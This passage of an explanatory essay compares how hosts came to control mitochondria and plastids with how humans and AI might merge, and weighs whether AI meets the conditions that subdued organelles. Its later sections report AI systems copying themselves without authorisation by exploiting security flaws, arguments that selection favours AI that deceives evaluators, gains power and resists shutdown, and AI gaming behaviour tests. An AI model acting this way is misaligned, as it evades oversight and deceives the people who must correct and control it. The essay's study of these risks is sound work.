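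Mitochondria and plastids have largely avoided this decline. Bennett and Moran think the main reason is that the genes controlling their replication moved to the host's nucleus. Insect symbionts still have many of their own replication genes, and a mutation in one of these can let a bacterium multiply faster than its neighbours. Most of the genes left in organelles are used for respiration or photosynthesis, so hosts with faulty versions tend to leave fewer offspring. If this explanation is right, mitochondria have lasted partly because they lost control of their own replication. The protection is incomplete, since selfish mitochondrial DNA has been found in worms and yeast.

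### Keeping an organelle after its first use, or losing it

Some hosts have kept plastids long after they stopped photosynthesising. The malaria parasite *Plasmodium*, for example, has one inherited from photosynthetic ancestors. Oborník's 2022 review explains how this can happen. Once a plastid supplies essential compounds such as fatty acids and haem, the host can lose its own way of making them, much as in the scenario in the first section. If its descendants later move somewhere photosynthesis is useless, such as inside an animal, they still need the plastid for those compounds.

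A host can discard an organelle only if it can get everything essential that the organelle supplies from another source. Oborník reports that only parasites are known to have lost their plastids completely. One example is *Cryptosporidium*, which causes diarrhoea in people. These parasites can take the missing compounds from their own hosts. *Monocercomonoides*, which has no mitochondria, lives in the gut without oxygen and seems to have acquired bacterial genes that let it make iron–sulphur clusters elsewhere in its cell.

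Host and organelle depend on each other, but the organelle is much more dependent. In rare cases, eukaryotes have lost an organelle and survived, but biologists know of no mitochondrion or plastid that has returned to life outside a cell.

### How often does a symbiont become an organelle?

Biologists widely accept four bacteria as the ancestors of organelles: those that became mitochondria, the plastids of plants and algae, the chromatophore of *Paulinella* and the nitroplast. A few others, such as the bacterium in *Angomonas*, are close to the boundary between endosymbiont and organelle. Oborník also counts at least six cases in which a eukaryote gained a plastid by taking in an alga that already had one.

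Endosymbiosis is extremely common, but organelles are a very unusual result of it. *Metabolic Contributions of an Alphaproteobacterial Endosymbiont in the Apicomplexan Cardiosporidium cionae* cites estimates that *Wolbachia* alone infects between 25 and 70 per cent of insects. The main groups of sap-feeding insects that Bennett and Moran list include about 56,000 described species, and most of these groups rely on inherited symbionts.

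It is hard to estimate how unusual this outcome is, because counting species doesn't tell us how many times an association began. About 5,000 species of aphid owe their *Buchnera* to one infection, and the millions of eukaryotic species with mitochondria likewise count as one success. An estimate would divide the number of organelle origins by the number of separate endosymbioses, but nobody knows how many endosymbioses there have been.

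Büyüktaş, Lorberg and de Vries (2025), in *Evolution of molecular communication in the permanent Azolla symbiosis*, note that inherited symbionts usually need their hosts, but the hosts rarely need them to survive. The water fern *Azolla* is an exception and has kept its cyanobacterium for at least 60 million years. Endosymbiosis is even rarer when the host is a bacterium or an archaeon. Zachar and Boza treat mitochondria as the only presumed case. Some mealybugs have one bacterium living inside another, but both are inside the insect's cells.

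The ages of the known organelles suggest that many others may have disappeared. The chromatophore and the nitroplast both arose within about the past 140 million years. At that rate, about 22 organelles would have arisen between the last common ancestor of living eukaryotes, some 1.7 billion years ago, and the start of that period. Biologists know of only one from that interval that came from a free-living bacterium, the plastid. The others may have died out with their hosts, may still exist in organisms that nobody has examined closely, or may never have existed, since two recent cases are far too few to establish a steady rate.

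### The cases that left no trace

Survivorship bias is the error of judging a process only by the cases that lasted. Suppose that 1,000 lines of bacteria became unable to live outside their hosts. In one history, 900 of them destroyed themselves and their hosts, 98 were lost or replaced, and two became organelles. In another, none destroyed its host, 998 were lost or replaced, and two became organelles. In either history, a biologist who looked only at organelles a billion years later would see only dependent bacteria that had ended up under host control.

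The real record is biased in the same direction, because the failures biologists know about are mostly the mild ones. A host that replaces its symbiont may leave living descendants, so biologists can sometimes work out what happened. In sap-feeding insects, for example, old and new symbionts often live in different types of cell. A single-celled host that died out with its bacteria a billion years ago probably left no recognisable trace.

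The same problem affects estimates of how often parasites become helpful. Sørensen, Lowe and colleagues cite a study that inferred parasitic origins for 32 of 42 beneficial bacterial symbionts. This suggests that many helpful symbionts began as parasites, but it doesn't show that most parasites become helpful, because the study only included symbionts that were already beneficial.

The word "organelle" also introduces a bias. Biologists generally use it only once a symbiont depends on imported host proteins, which gives the host a good deal of control. Organelles are therefore subordinate to their hosts partly by definition. If a bacterium became just as dependent but escaped host control, biologists would call it a parasite or an endosymbiont.

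The known cases show that absorption has happened several times in unrelated bacteria, but that it is rare compared with the number of endosymbioses. We can't estimate from these cases how likely a newly dependent symbiont is to come under host control rather than harm its host, be replaced or die out with it.

Estimating that would require following many new associations from the start and counting the failures. The laboratory experiments described earlier do this only on a very small scale, and usually with help from the researchers. Boscaro and colleagues surveyed every symbiont in a group, which avoids picking out the successes but still includes only the hosts that survived.

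## If people and AI merged in this way, who would be the mitochondrion?

Even if dependent symbionts nearly always came under their hosts' control, this would reassure people only if they were the host. The argument from dependence assumes that they are, because human civilisation came first, it surrounds AI with power stations, chip factories and laws, and AI still relies on it. On this view, AI is the newcomer that moves in and comes under its host's control.

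The same biology also allows the roles to be reversed. A mitochondrion supplies energy, while the nucleus holds most of the instructions and coordinates the cell. If people supplied energy, labour and children while AI stored the knowledge and made the decisions, they would be the mitochondria. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey has explored this comparison in three papers, and AI has a more commanding role in the later two than in the first.

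### An AI that children inherit

An evolutionary individual is a unit that varies, reproduces and passes on its traits as a whole, so selection can act on it. A eukaryotic cell and its mitochondria form one such individual, although their ancestors reproduced separately. Rainey (2023) argues in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* that a person and an AI could also form one together.

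AI devices don't have offspring, which is the obvious obstacle to such a merger. Rainey responds that outside conditions can make two partners reproduce as a unit before they have evolved a way to do so. He calls this scaffolding, and illustrates it with an experiment on two strains of bacteria that differed only in whether they glowed red or green. The experimenters put equal mixtures, which looked yellow, into 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they kept 30 mixtures, discarded the rest, and started two new mixtures from each survivor.

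When the experimenters chose the survivors at random, the faster-growing green strain had taken over every mixture after 35 rounds, but when they kept the yellowest ones, both strains persisted. Rainey predicts that with further selection the strains would evolve their own ways of keeping the balance. Models support this, but the experiment shows only that a rule imposed from outside can keep both strains in the mixture.

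For people, the rule could be a law that everyone has a personal AI and that parents copy the contents of theirs to a new device for each child. Selection could then favour some pairs of person and AI over others. The AI would depend on its person from the start. Rainey expects people to become dependent on their AIs too, until the pairs would stay together without the law. Some families already do something similar when they hand down phones with their apps and data.

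Rainey calls such a transition "imminently realizable". That is plausible for the law but much less plausible for the evolution that would follow. The experiment's 35 rounds took 70 days, while 35 human generations would take roughly a thousand years. People can come to rely on a device within months, but their children do not inherit that need the way they inherit a need for mitochondria.

Rainey also considers the objection that all this could apply to hammers, which people rely on, improve and hand down. He replies that a hammer barely responds to its user, whereas AI can learn from a person and prompt them to act immediately, so people and AI could adapt to each other much faster.

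In this first version, AI is in roughly the mitochondrion's position, since it depends on a person and passes from parent to child. Rainey suggests that it should come from only one parent, as mitochondria usually do, to avoid conflict. His main fear is that other people, such as a government or a religious group, could alter what passes between generations to steer behaviour. But he also thinks more advanced AI might come to determine how the information is passed on, which would make it much less like a mitochondrion.

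### AI as the coordinating centre

In 2025 Rainey and Michael Hochberg, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Montpellier, gave AI the nucleus's role. In their *PNAS* article, *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, they imagine an AI that does not reproduce but is present throughout the world's institutions, advising people and coordinating what they do. In the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's summary, *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), people would provide reproduction and energy while AI served as the informational hub.

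Rainey and Hochberg see early signs of this. AI already influences people's choice of partner, their careers and access to education. People also train AI, which then shapes how they behave, and they may find it increasingly hard to manage without it.

In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, a reply to the article, Shi (2026) points out that influence and dependence don't show that AI has become a centre of control. A driver may depend on a navigation system that is still just an outside aid. Shi describes five levels of integration. At the lowest, people can put the AI aside without changing their habits. At the highest, person and AI jointly keep and revise the same memories and use them across many kinds of thinking. Shi finds no established case of the highest level.

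This helps to check claims that people and AI already share a mind, but it helps less in deciding who is in charge. The nucleus controls mitochondria without any shared thought, and people could likewise lose control to AI long before they reached Shi's highest level.

Rainey and Hochberg acknowledge that their comparison is imperfect, because the eukaryotic cell came from two lineages that each reproduced independently, whereas people make AI. In this respect AI is more like agriculture or language, which changed human evolution without merging with people into a new individual.

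Hochberg says that such a transformation would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because many past transitions produced more complex and stable organisation even though the parts lost their autonomy. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025), he and Rainey also want people to study past transitions so that they can steer this one and keep their agency. These positions are hard to combine, because if the parts usually lose their autonomy, past transitions offer few examples of how to keep it.

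### A partner of people's own making

Rainey's *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026) addresses the problem that people make AI themselves. In an autogenic transition, a lineage produces a new component, and the two come to reproduce together as a new individual. Most things that lineages produce, such as duplicated genes, tools and languages, never lead to such a transition. Sometimes a product becomes a separate lineage instead. Certain cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish began as one animal's own cells and now spread between animals.

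Rainey also describes experiments in which mutant microbes that exploited simple groups of cells came to seed new groups. This may be the closest precedent for something a lineage produced taking over an important part of that lineage's reproduction. But those mutants and the cells they exploited were close relatives, unlike AI and people.

Rainey then describes three routes by which people and AI might become one individual, or come close to it:

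| Route | How the AI continues | Would person and AI reproduce as a unit? |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent AI | People retrain and update it, but it has no offspring | No, though it could affect which people have children |
| AI lineages | It reproduces and evolves separately from people | Yes, if the two lineages became closely tied |
| Inherited AI | Parents pass a version on to their children | Yes |

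Today's large language models broadly fit the first route, which is also the route in the 2025 article. The second route is the most like the meeting of two microbes, and Rainey expects it to involve conflicts of interest that would require some way to punish or avoid bad partners. He considers the third route, which develops his 2023 proposal, the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition. The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) stresses that the paper does not predict that any of this will happen.

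His most realistic example involves companies, which compete but don't usually have offspring that resemble them. If an AI held a company's routines, knowledge and training methods, a copy of that AI could recruit new staff elsewhere and recreate the company. Competition would favour the companies that copied themselves most reliably, and these would probably select and keep people who followed the AI's procedures.

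This could happen much faster than the evolution of inherited AI, because companies can multiply without waiting for human generations. The staff would also be in a weaker position than mitochondria because, like the bacteria in *Euplotes*, they would be necessary as a group but individually replaceable.

Rainey warns that people might not end up in control just because they started the process. Once selection acts on the whole, it does not favor parts because of where they came from. Control could go to whichever part is best placed to coordinate reproduction, development and the flow of information. People could therefore become like mitochondria, essential but subordinate.

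Rainey warns that starting a merger doesn't guarantee control of it. The eukaryotic cell supports this warning less well than it seems to, because nobody knows which partner began the association. If the bacterium invaded, the partner that started the process ended up subordinate. If the host swallowed the bacterium, as probably happened with plastids, the partner that started it stayed in control. But the warning could be true even if the partner that starts a merger usually ends up in control.

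### The case for welcoming a union

Other writers find the same history reassuring. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial* (2025), Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice-president and author of *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), defines intelligence as the ability to predict and influence the future, and links the growth of human intelligence to people living together and cooperating. A talk announcement from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center describes the evolution of life, brains and AI as stages of one process, "computational symbiogenesis", in which separate things join to form more capable wholes.

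Summarising what this means for AI, the blogger Deric Bownds (2026) says the step from human thought to human thought combined with AI is like the step from free-living microbes to the eukaryotic cell. He therefore considers it a mistake to think of AI as an invader. He adds that people already live inside corporations, religions and markets, which exceed any individual mind.

The most reassuring part of this account is that such transitions keep what came before. In a conversation published as Antikythera's *What Is Intelligence?*, Agüera y Arcas describes human bodies as colonies of joined bacteria that are still inside us. Reboil's *What is Intelligence?* (2025), a summary of one of his talks, reports that he expects human thinking to find a new role, as mitochondria did.

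This is a good reason to doubt that a more capable whole must replace its parts. But very little of the original bacterium is left in a human mitochondrion. The merger that produced mitochondria also left countless other bacteria independent, whereas if all of humanity merged with AI, no independent people would remain.

Others go further and argue that a close union is the only stable future in which people still matter. One version of the argument works by elimination:

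- If people and AI are enemies, the conflict lasts only until one side wins.
- If AI is a servant, competition rewards whoever gives it more freedom to plan and set goals, so control gradually weakens.
- If people isolate AI and use it only for advice, it is either much less useful or influential anyway, because people act on what it recommends.
- If AI rules, people lose their leverage, and nothing prevents it from eventually discarding them.

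The remaining possibility is a partnership modelled on the mitochondrion, in which neither side can manage without the other and neither has sole control. Its supporters propose that no AI should be able to move money or launch weapons without approval from several separate systems under human supervision. They also want AI training to depend on regular feedback from many different people, who could veto changes, and they want many competing AI systems so that none could dominate.

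These safeguards may be worth having, but the argument by elimination is weaker than it seems. Its supporters reject rule by AI because it would be bad for people, though they accept that it might be stable. Competition would weaken a partnership, as it weakens control over a servant, because a country or company that skipped the approvals could act faster than its rivals.

A more basic problem is that the mitochondrion is not an equal partner. The cell and its mitochondria need each other, but the nucleus controls nearly everything. Mitochondria do affect the cell, and can even help trigger its death, but largely through proteins that nuclear genes encode. This unequal union has lasted for more than a billion years. Biologists call a merger of unrelated partners an "egalitarian" transition, but the term does not mean that the partners end up with equal power.

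Forming a single individual does not guarantee a fair exchange, either. In *Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?*, Hu-Bolz and Stovold (2025) modelled a person, a generative AI and the person's wider surroundings as three players in a game. The person and the AI could form one individual by a measure based on information flow, but this did not settle whether the AI was a parasite feeding on information from the person.

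Lasting cooperation does not require a merger. Many corals, for example, depend on algae that can still live without them. *Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, including Hochberg, 2026) describes close pairings of people and AI as tightly coupled but still distinct. Such pairings might preserve more human independence than the merger some writers recommend.

### What decides which partner is in control

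Four biological criteria could distinguish the host from the symbiont: which partner is larger, which surrounds the other, which holds the genes, and which controls the other's reproduction. All four give the same answer for mitochondria, but not for people and AI.

Size is the least helpful guide to which partner would be the mitochondrion. The chromatophore of the amoeba *Paulinella* is far larger than its free-living relatives, yet it came under the amoeba's control. There is also no obvious way to compare the size of a civilisation with that of an AI, which could run on one computer or on thousands.

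If the host is the partner that surrounds the other, civilisation seems to be the host, because the computers that run AI are in buildings that people own and countries that people govern. But the staff of Rainey's self-copying company would work inside a system that an AI coordinated. In biology too, the partner on the inside may end up in control. On one view of how eukaryotes began, a bacterium took in an archaeon that became the nucleus, the cell's control centre.

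Who holds the genes depends on what counts as a gene. If genes are the instructions for building AI, people currently hold them, since companies own the code and the trained models. This favours the hopeful casting, in which AI is the mitochondrion. If genes are the knowledge that a society needs to run, AI could come to hold more and more of them, as Rainey and Hochberg suggest. Both readings are reasonable because the nucleus stores instructions for both the mitochondrion and the rest of the cell. People and AI could divide these two roles between them.

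The host is probably best identified as the partner that controls the other's reproduction. *Angomonas* controls its bacterium's division, even though none of the host proteins known to act on the bacterium came from the bacterium's genes. By this measure, people are currently the host, because they decide which AI systems to train, copy and shut down, while AI has at most an indirect influence on who has children.

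But rival companies and governments make these decisions, and most individuals have little say in them, so "people" are not a single host with a single nucleus. If a law required children to inherit their parents' AI, whoever wrote the rules about what to copy would have much of the nucleus's power. Most people could then be subordinate even though humans were still in charge of AI.

Speed of change also seems to favour people. In Frean and Abraham's model, the partner that evolves faster tends to end up exploited, and AI changes much faster than people do. But this holds only if the slower partner rewards help and withholds resources when it receives no help, and if AI is subject to similar selection.

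None of these tests measures which partner needs the other more. The nucleus could not function without the energy that mitochondria supply, yet it controls their division. Similarly, AI could still need people for electricity and labour while deciding which AI systems to build and which people to employ.

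## Do the conditions that subdued organelles hold for designed AI?

People currently decide which AI systems to build, copy and shut down, so by the most useful biological test, people are the host. Whether they will stay the host is less certain. Hosts gained control of mitochondria and plastids under particular conditions. AI meets some of these conditions only because companies choose to maintain them, and it barely meets others.

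### Confinement to one host

A mitochondrion can leave descendants only inside its host's descendants. An AI model is much easier to move because it is essentially a very large file of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who has the weights can copy them exactly and run the model on any suitable computers.

Some companies keep their weights on guarded servers and let customers use the model only over the internet. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, and a published model can outlast the company that made it. In Lynch and colleagues' model of symbiosis, even rare movement between hosts could favour symbionts that exploit them. If each company or country counts as a host, a published AI model moves between hosts far more freely than any organelle. A guarded model is more like an organelle in this respect, but only while its weights stay on the company's servers.

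### Reproducing alone

No mitochondrion can reproduce outside a cell. Whether AI can reproduce without people depends on which part of the process counts as reproduction:

| What has to happen | Who or what does it in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Copying a trained model | Usually people, but AI systems have done it in tests |
| Running the copy | Computers that people own, power and repair |
| Designing and training a better model | People, with AI doing a growing share |
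| Making chips, building power stations, replacing broken parts | Mostly people, using machines |

Copying is the easiest step for AI to do alone. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and others in which they exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies. An escaped copy would still need a computer to run on, so it would resemble the parasite *Rickettsia*, which needs a host but can harm one and move to another.

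The need for hardware is a much stronger constraint. Chips fail, data centres need constant power, and no robot workforce can yet run the whole supply chain. If everyone stopped working, AI would soon stop too. But this gives people leverage only if they act together, because a stolen or escaped model needs somebody's computers, but not necessarily its developer's. Forecasters also disagree about whether AI will need human labour for years or decades.

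### Essential functions in the host's keeping

The nucleus holds the genes for copying mitochondrial DNA and dividing mitochondria. AI developers similarly control the training programs and decide which models to train and release. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) assumes that people will keep part of this control even when AI systems design their own successors. In the model, the AI proposes new designs and people decide how much computing power each one gets.

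The comparison with the nucleus has two weaknesses, however. Mitochondria no longer have the genes that moved to the nucleus, so one that escaped from its cell could not maintain itself. A developer may hold the original weights of an AI system, but an escaped copy would be just as complete. Gene transfer was also almost impossible to reverse, whereas a company could give an AI system control of its own training at any time.

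AI's share of the work of building AI is rising quickly. By mid-2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's production code, according to The Decoder. That share was low before Anthropic launched its coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025. The company's engineers were also shipping eight times as much code per day, on average, as in 2024. These figures don't measure how far Claude decides what to build.

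AI has improved at a similar speed on other measures. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which AI systems have to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. They succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024, and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later.

As of Anthropic's June report, no AI system could design its successor entirely on its own. People still check much of the work, but The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck. A company in a hurry therefore has a reason to review less, and control could then pass to AI gradually, without anyone deciding to hand it over.

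### Few competing copies

A host with only one symbiont faces little danger from competition among symbionts. AI companies run many copies of a model at once, but this does not by itself create that danger, because selection cannot favour one identical copy over another. Mitochondria come to differ because their DNA mutates, but computers routinely copy files without a single error.

Copies of the same model can still behave differently if their instructions differ. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, tested what happens when such copies compete. Each run had 20 agents that used the same Claude model to solve arithmetic problems. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model before each task. When an agent went bankrupt, the team replaced it with one whose prompt was a reworded version of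 a successful agent's.

In one market, each answer earned 100 units but a wrong answer brought a fine of 500, so an agent had to be right 80 per cent of the time to break even. Over 25 rounds, average accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent. In the other market, wrong answers brought no fine, but agents paid one unit for every token (a short piece of text) they produced. Agents started with 1,000 units and used about 309 tokens per answer. At that rate an agent lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth. By the end, average use had fallen to 160 tokens per answer and accuracy to 10 per cent.

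The agents did not plan this, because nobody told them the payment rules or whether their answers were right. The prompts that survived in the second market were instructions to answer without showing any working, which the model needs to do to get such sums right. When the team removed agents at random instead, accuracy did not fall, so the rewording alone does not explain the collapse.

Few real customers would knowingly keep paying for wrong answers, so the experiment probably exaggerates the danger where people can easily check the work. But it shows that selection can act on exact copies of a model through their instructions, and can ruin a trait nobody meant to change.

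### A shared fate

A mitochondrion that weakens its cell is less likely to be passed on, which is why yeast with faulty mitochondrial DNA is rare in the wild. An AI system that harms the company using it can be in a similar position, since the company may replace it or go out of business. But the same pressure can favour a system that harms people outside the company. If an AI system made its company richer by misleading customers, rival companies would have a reason to adopt it too.

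Selection among hosts also requires many hosts. Healthy yeast cells can replace sick ones, but there is only one human civilisation, so no healthier one could replace it if AI ruined it. There are many companies and countries, but AI models can move between them. People therefore have to replace selection among hosts by testing AI systems and withdrawing the harmful ones.

### A very long time

The chromatophore of *Paulinella* took tens of thousands of years, on average, to lose each gene. AI may not need that long to change as much. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023) points out that evolution depends on the number of generations, not on years, and that many AI generations could pass within minutes. A thousand generations would take about 167 years if a new one appeared every two months, but only about six weeks if one appeared every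 hour.

AI can also change more in each generation. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, summarizing earlier work by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, says evolving AI will be able to pass on acquired improvements and to improve by design, without waiting for useful mutations.

In Frean and Abraham's model, the fast-evolving symbionts ended up exploited, but only because their hosts could already tell which of them were helping. People are still working out how to tell this about AI systems, and rapid change in AI gives them less time to do it. They can't rewrite laws and tests every six weeks, though they can do so far faster than a cell can evolve a new protein.

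### Selfish competitors or domesticated animals?

Hendrycks expects competition to make AI selfish. He starts from three conditions that together are enough for natural selection: individuals vary, they pass on their traits, and some traits lead to more descendants than others. AI systems meet all three, since developers make many different systems and copy features from the successful ones.

He then argues that companies that give AI more freedom will outcompete more cautious ones. An AI system that breaks the law when it can avoid getting caught has more options than one that never breaks it, and will generally do better. Systems that deceive people, gain power and resist shutdown could therefore spread even if nobody wanted them to.

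The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that dogs meet the same three conditions. Many breeds became gentle and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding. The usual test of domestication is whether people control an animal's reproduction, and by that test AI is domesticated. Developers decide which systems to continue; GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild. Developers also usually have good reason to discard deceptive systems.

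Boudry and Friederich do not claim that domesticated AI is safe, since an army could breed AI to kill, much as people have bred fighting dogs. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could become very dangerous if they "went feral", copying themselves and competing without human supervision.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think the comparison with domestic animals is too reassuring. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, thousands of users and competitors can modify it and choose which versions to keep. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that this is still breeding, since medieval farmers developed their crops without a central plan and people with different tastes produced very different dogs. This is a good answer to the claim that published models are already feral. It is less reassuring about the results, because thousands of breeders can all want the same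 thing, such as a lower price. People set the payment rules in Pilgrim's second market, yet the agents it produced were nearly always wrong.

Breeders can also select only for traits they can observe. Müller and colleagues argue that people will have to judge complex AI by its behaviour, and so may miss rare but catastrophic faults. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers that dog breeders knew nothing about genes either. But a dog cannot work out which traits its breeder wants and fake them. Boudry and Friederich accept that a selfish AI might do this, but object that the argument assumes the selfishness Hendrycks is trying to explain.

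In Harris's model, deception can spread without any selfish motive, so the model may avoid that objection. Suppose evaluators give an honest system 10 points for its ability. Another system deserves only 9, but its answers mislead the evaluators into adding 3 more. If computing power is allocated in proportion to the scores, the misleading system's line grows 1.2 times as fast in each generation. After ten generations, its size relative to the honest line has grown about sixfold. Harris suggests selecting systems by their performance on objective tasks instead of by human judgement. His model leaves out the possibility that AI systems communicate or adapt their designs to how people behave, so it may miss other risks.

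### What evidence would settle the dispute?

Harris also sets out the Price equation, which biologists use to separate two causes of change in a trait. Applied to deception, it says:

change in average deception = effect of selection + effect of redesign

Selection raises the share of deceptive systems if they leave more successors than honest ones, but redesign lowers it if developers make successors more honest than their predecessors. Suppose half of all AI systems are deceptive, and these leave an average of 1.2 successors each, while honest ones leave 0.8. Selection alone would raise the deceptive share from 50 to 60 per cent. If developers then made a quarter of the deceptive successors honest, the share would fall to 45 per cent. Hendrycks could therefore be right about what competition favours even if Boudry and Friederich are right about the outcome.

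To tell whose account fits better, researchers would have to measure both effects. They could compare systems of similar ability and price to see whether the more deceptive ones win more customers or get copied more often. They would also have to check whether retraining removes deception or hides it. Rising scores on tests of good behaviour, which Boudry cites as a sign that domestication is working, could also mean that AI systems have become better at passing the tests without behaving better. Researchers therefore need tests that developers have not trained against, and ways to examine how a model reaches its answers.

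If AI systems were found surviving and spreading outside anyone's control, domestication would have failed for at least some of them. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to have measurable thresholds for when a deployed AI system has become able to evolve.

Boudry thinks some AI will probably go feral eventually, and he supports a ban on releasing AI agents that copy themselves. But he expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, and he points out that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. The history of computer viruses is encouraging, although they do not design improved versions of themselves. There is less reassurance in the record of parasites, because a parasite that wiped out its only host would usually have died out too, often without leaving a trace.

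### When the host gives its functions away

Organelles lost abilities as their hosts took them over. The bacteria could not foresee this, but an AI system that can plan could anticipate being absorbed and avoid it. People may also hand their own abilities to AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control this way even if no AI system ever tried to seize power.

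They argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well today because people vote and choose what to buy, and also because institutions need their work. Pay for labour accounts for about 60 per cent of US economic output, and consumer spending for about 70 per cent. If AI could do the work better and more cheaply, companies that kept their human staff would lose to those that replaced theirs. Governments could fund themselves by taxing AI profits and would have less reason to listen to their citizens.

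People might still live well on investments or state payments while losing their influence over the economy. In the worst case, AI businesses would outbid people for land and energy, and some people would struggle to afford necessities. Laws could prevent this, but companies that had grown rich from AI could spend money to oppose them.

The host of the first mitochondria also gave up a vital function. Lynch and colleagues note that the machinery for making energy moved from the host's outer membrane to the mitochondrion. The host came to depend on the mitochondrion for most of its energy, yet its nucleus gained control of the mitochondrion's division. This suggests that people could hand over a great deal of work to AI and stay in control, provided they still decided which AI systems to build and copy. AI's growing share of AI development is therefore more worrying than its spread into most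 other kinds of work.

People would also need to be able to switch AI off without ruining themselves. Many bacterial plasmids carry genes for a long-lasting poison and a short-lived antidote, so a cell that loses the plasmid dies. Hendrycks expects some AI agents to make themselves similarly hard to remove by becoming part of power grids and financial systems. Even AI that isn't selfish could become this hard to remove, for example if a bank dismissed everyone who knew how to run it without AI.

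The main reply to Kulveit and colleagues is that people don't have to be useful to stay in charge. Retired people do no paid work, but they vote, own property and draw pensions. If AI systems reliably did what people wanted, people could own them, tax their profits and use them to spot threats to human influence. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because anyone who kept people closely involved would lose out to competitors, and AI would work too fast and on too large a scale for people to supervise.

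Pensioners are also a weaker example than they seem, because they live in countries that still need workers, and most of them used to work. But they show that laws can protect people whose labour nobody needs. Such laws would be much easier to pass while governments and companies still depend on human work.
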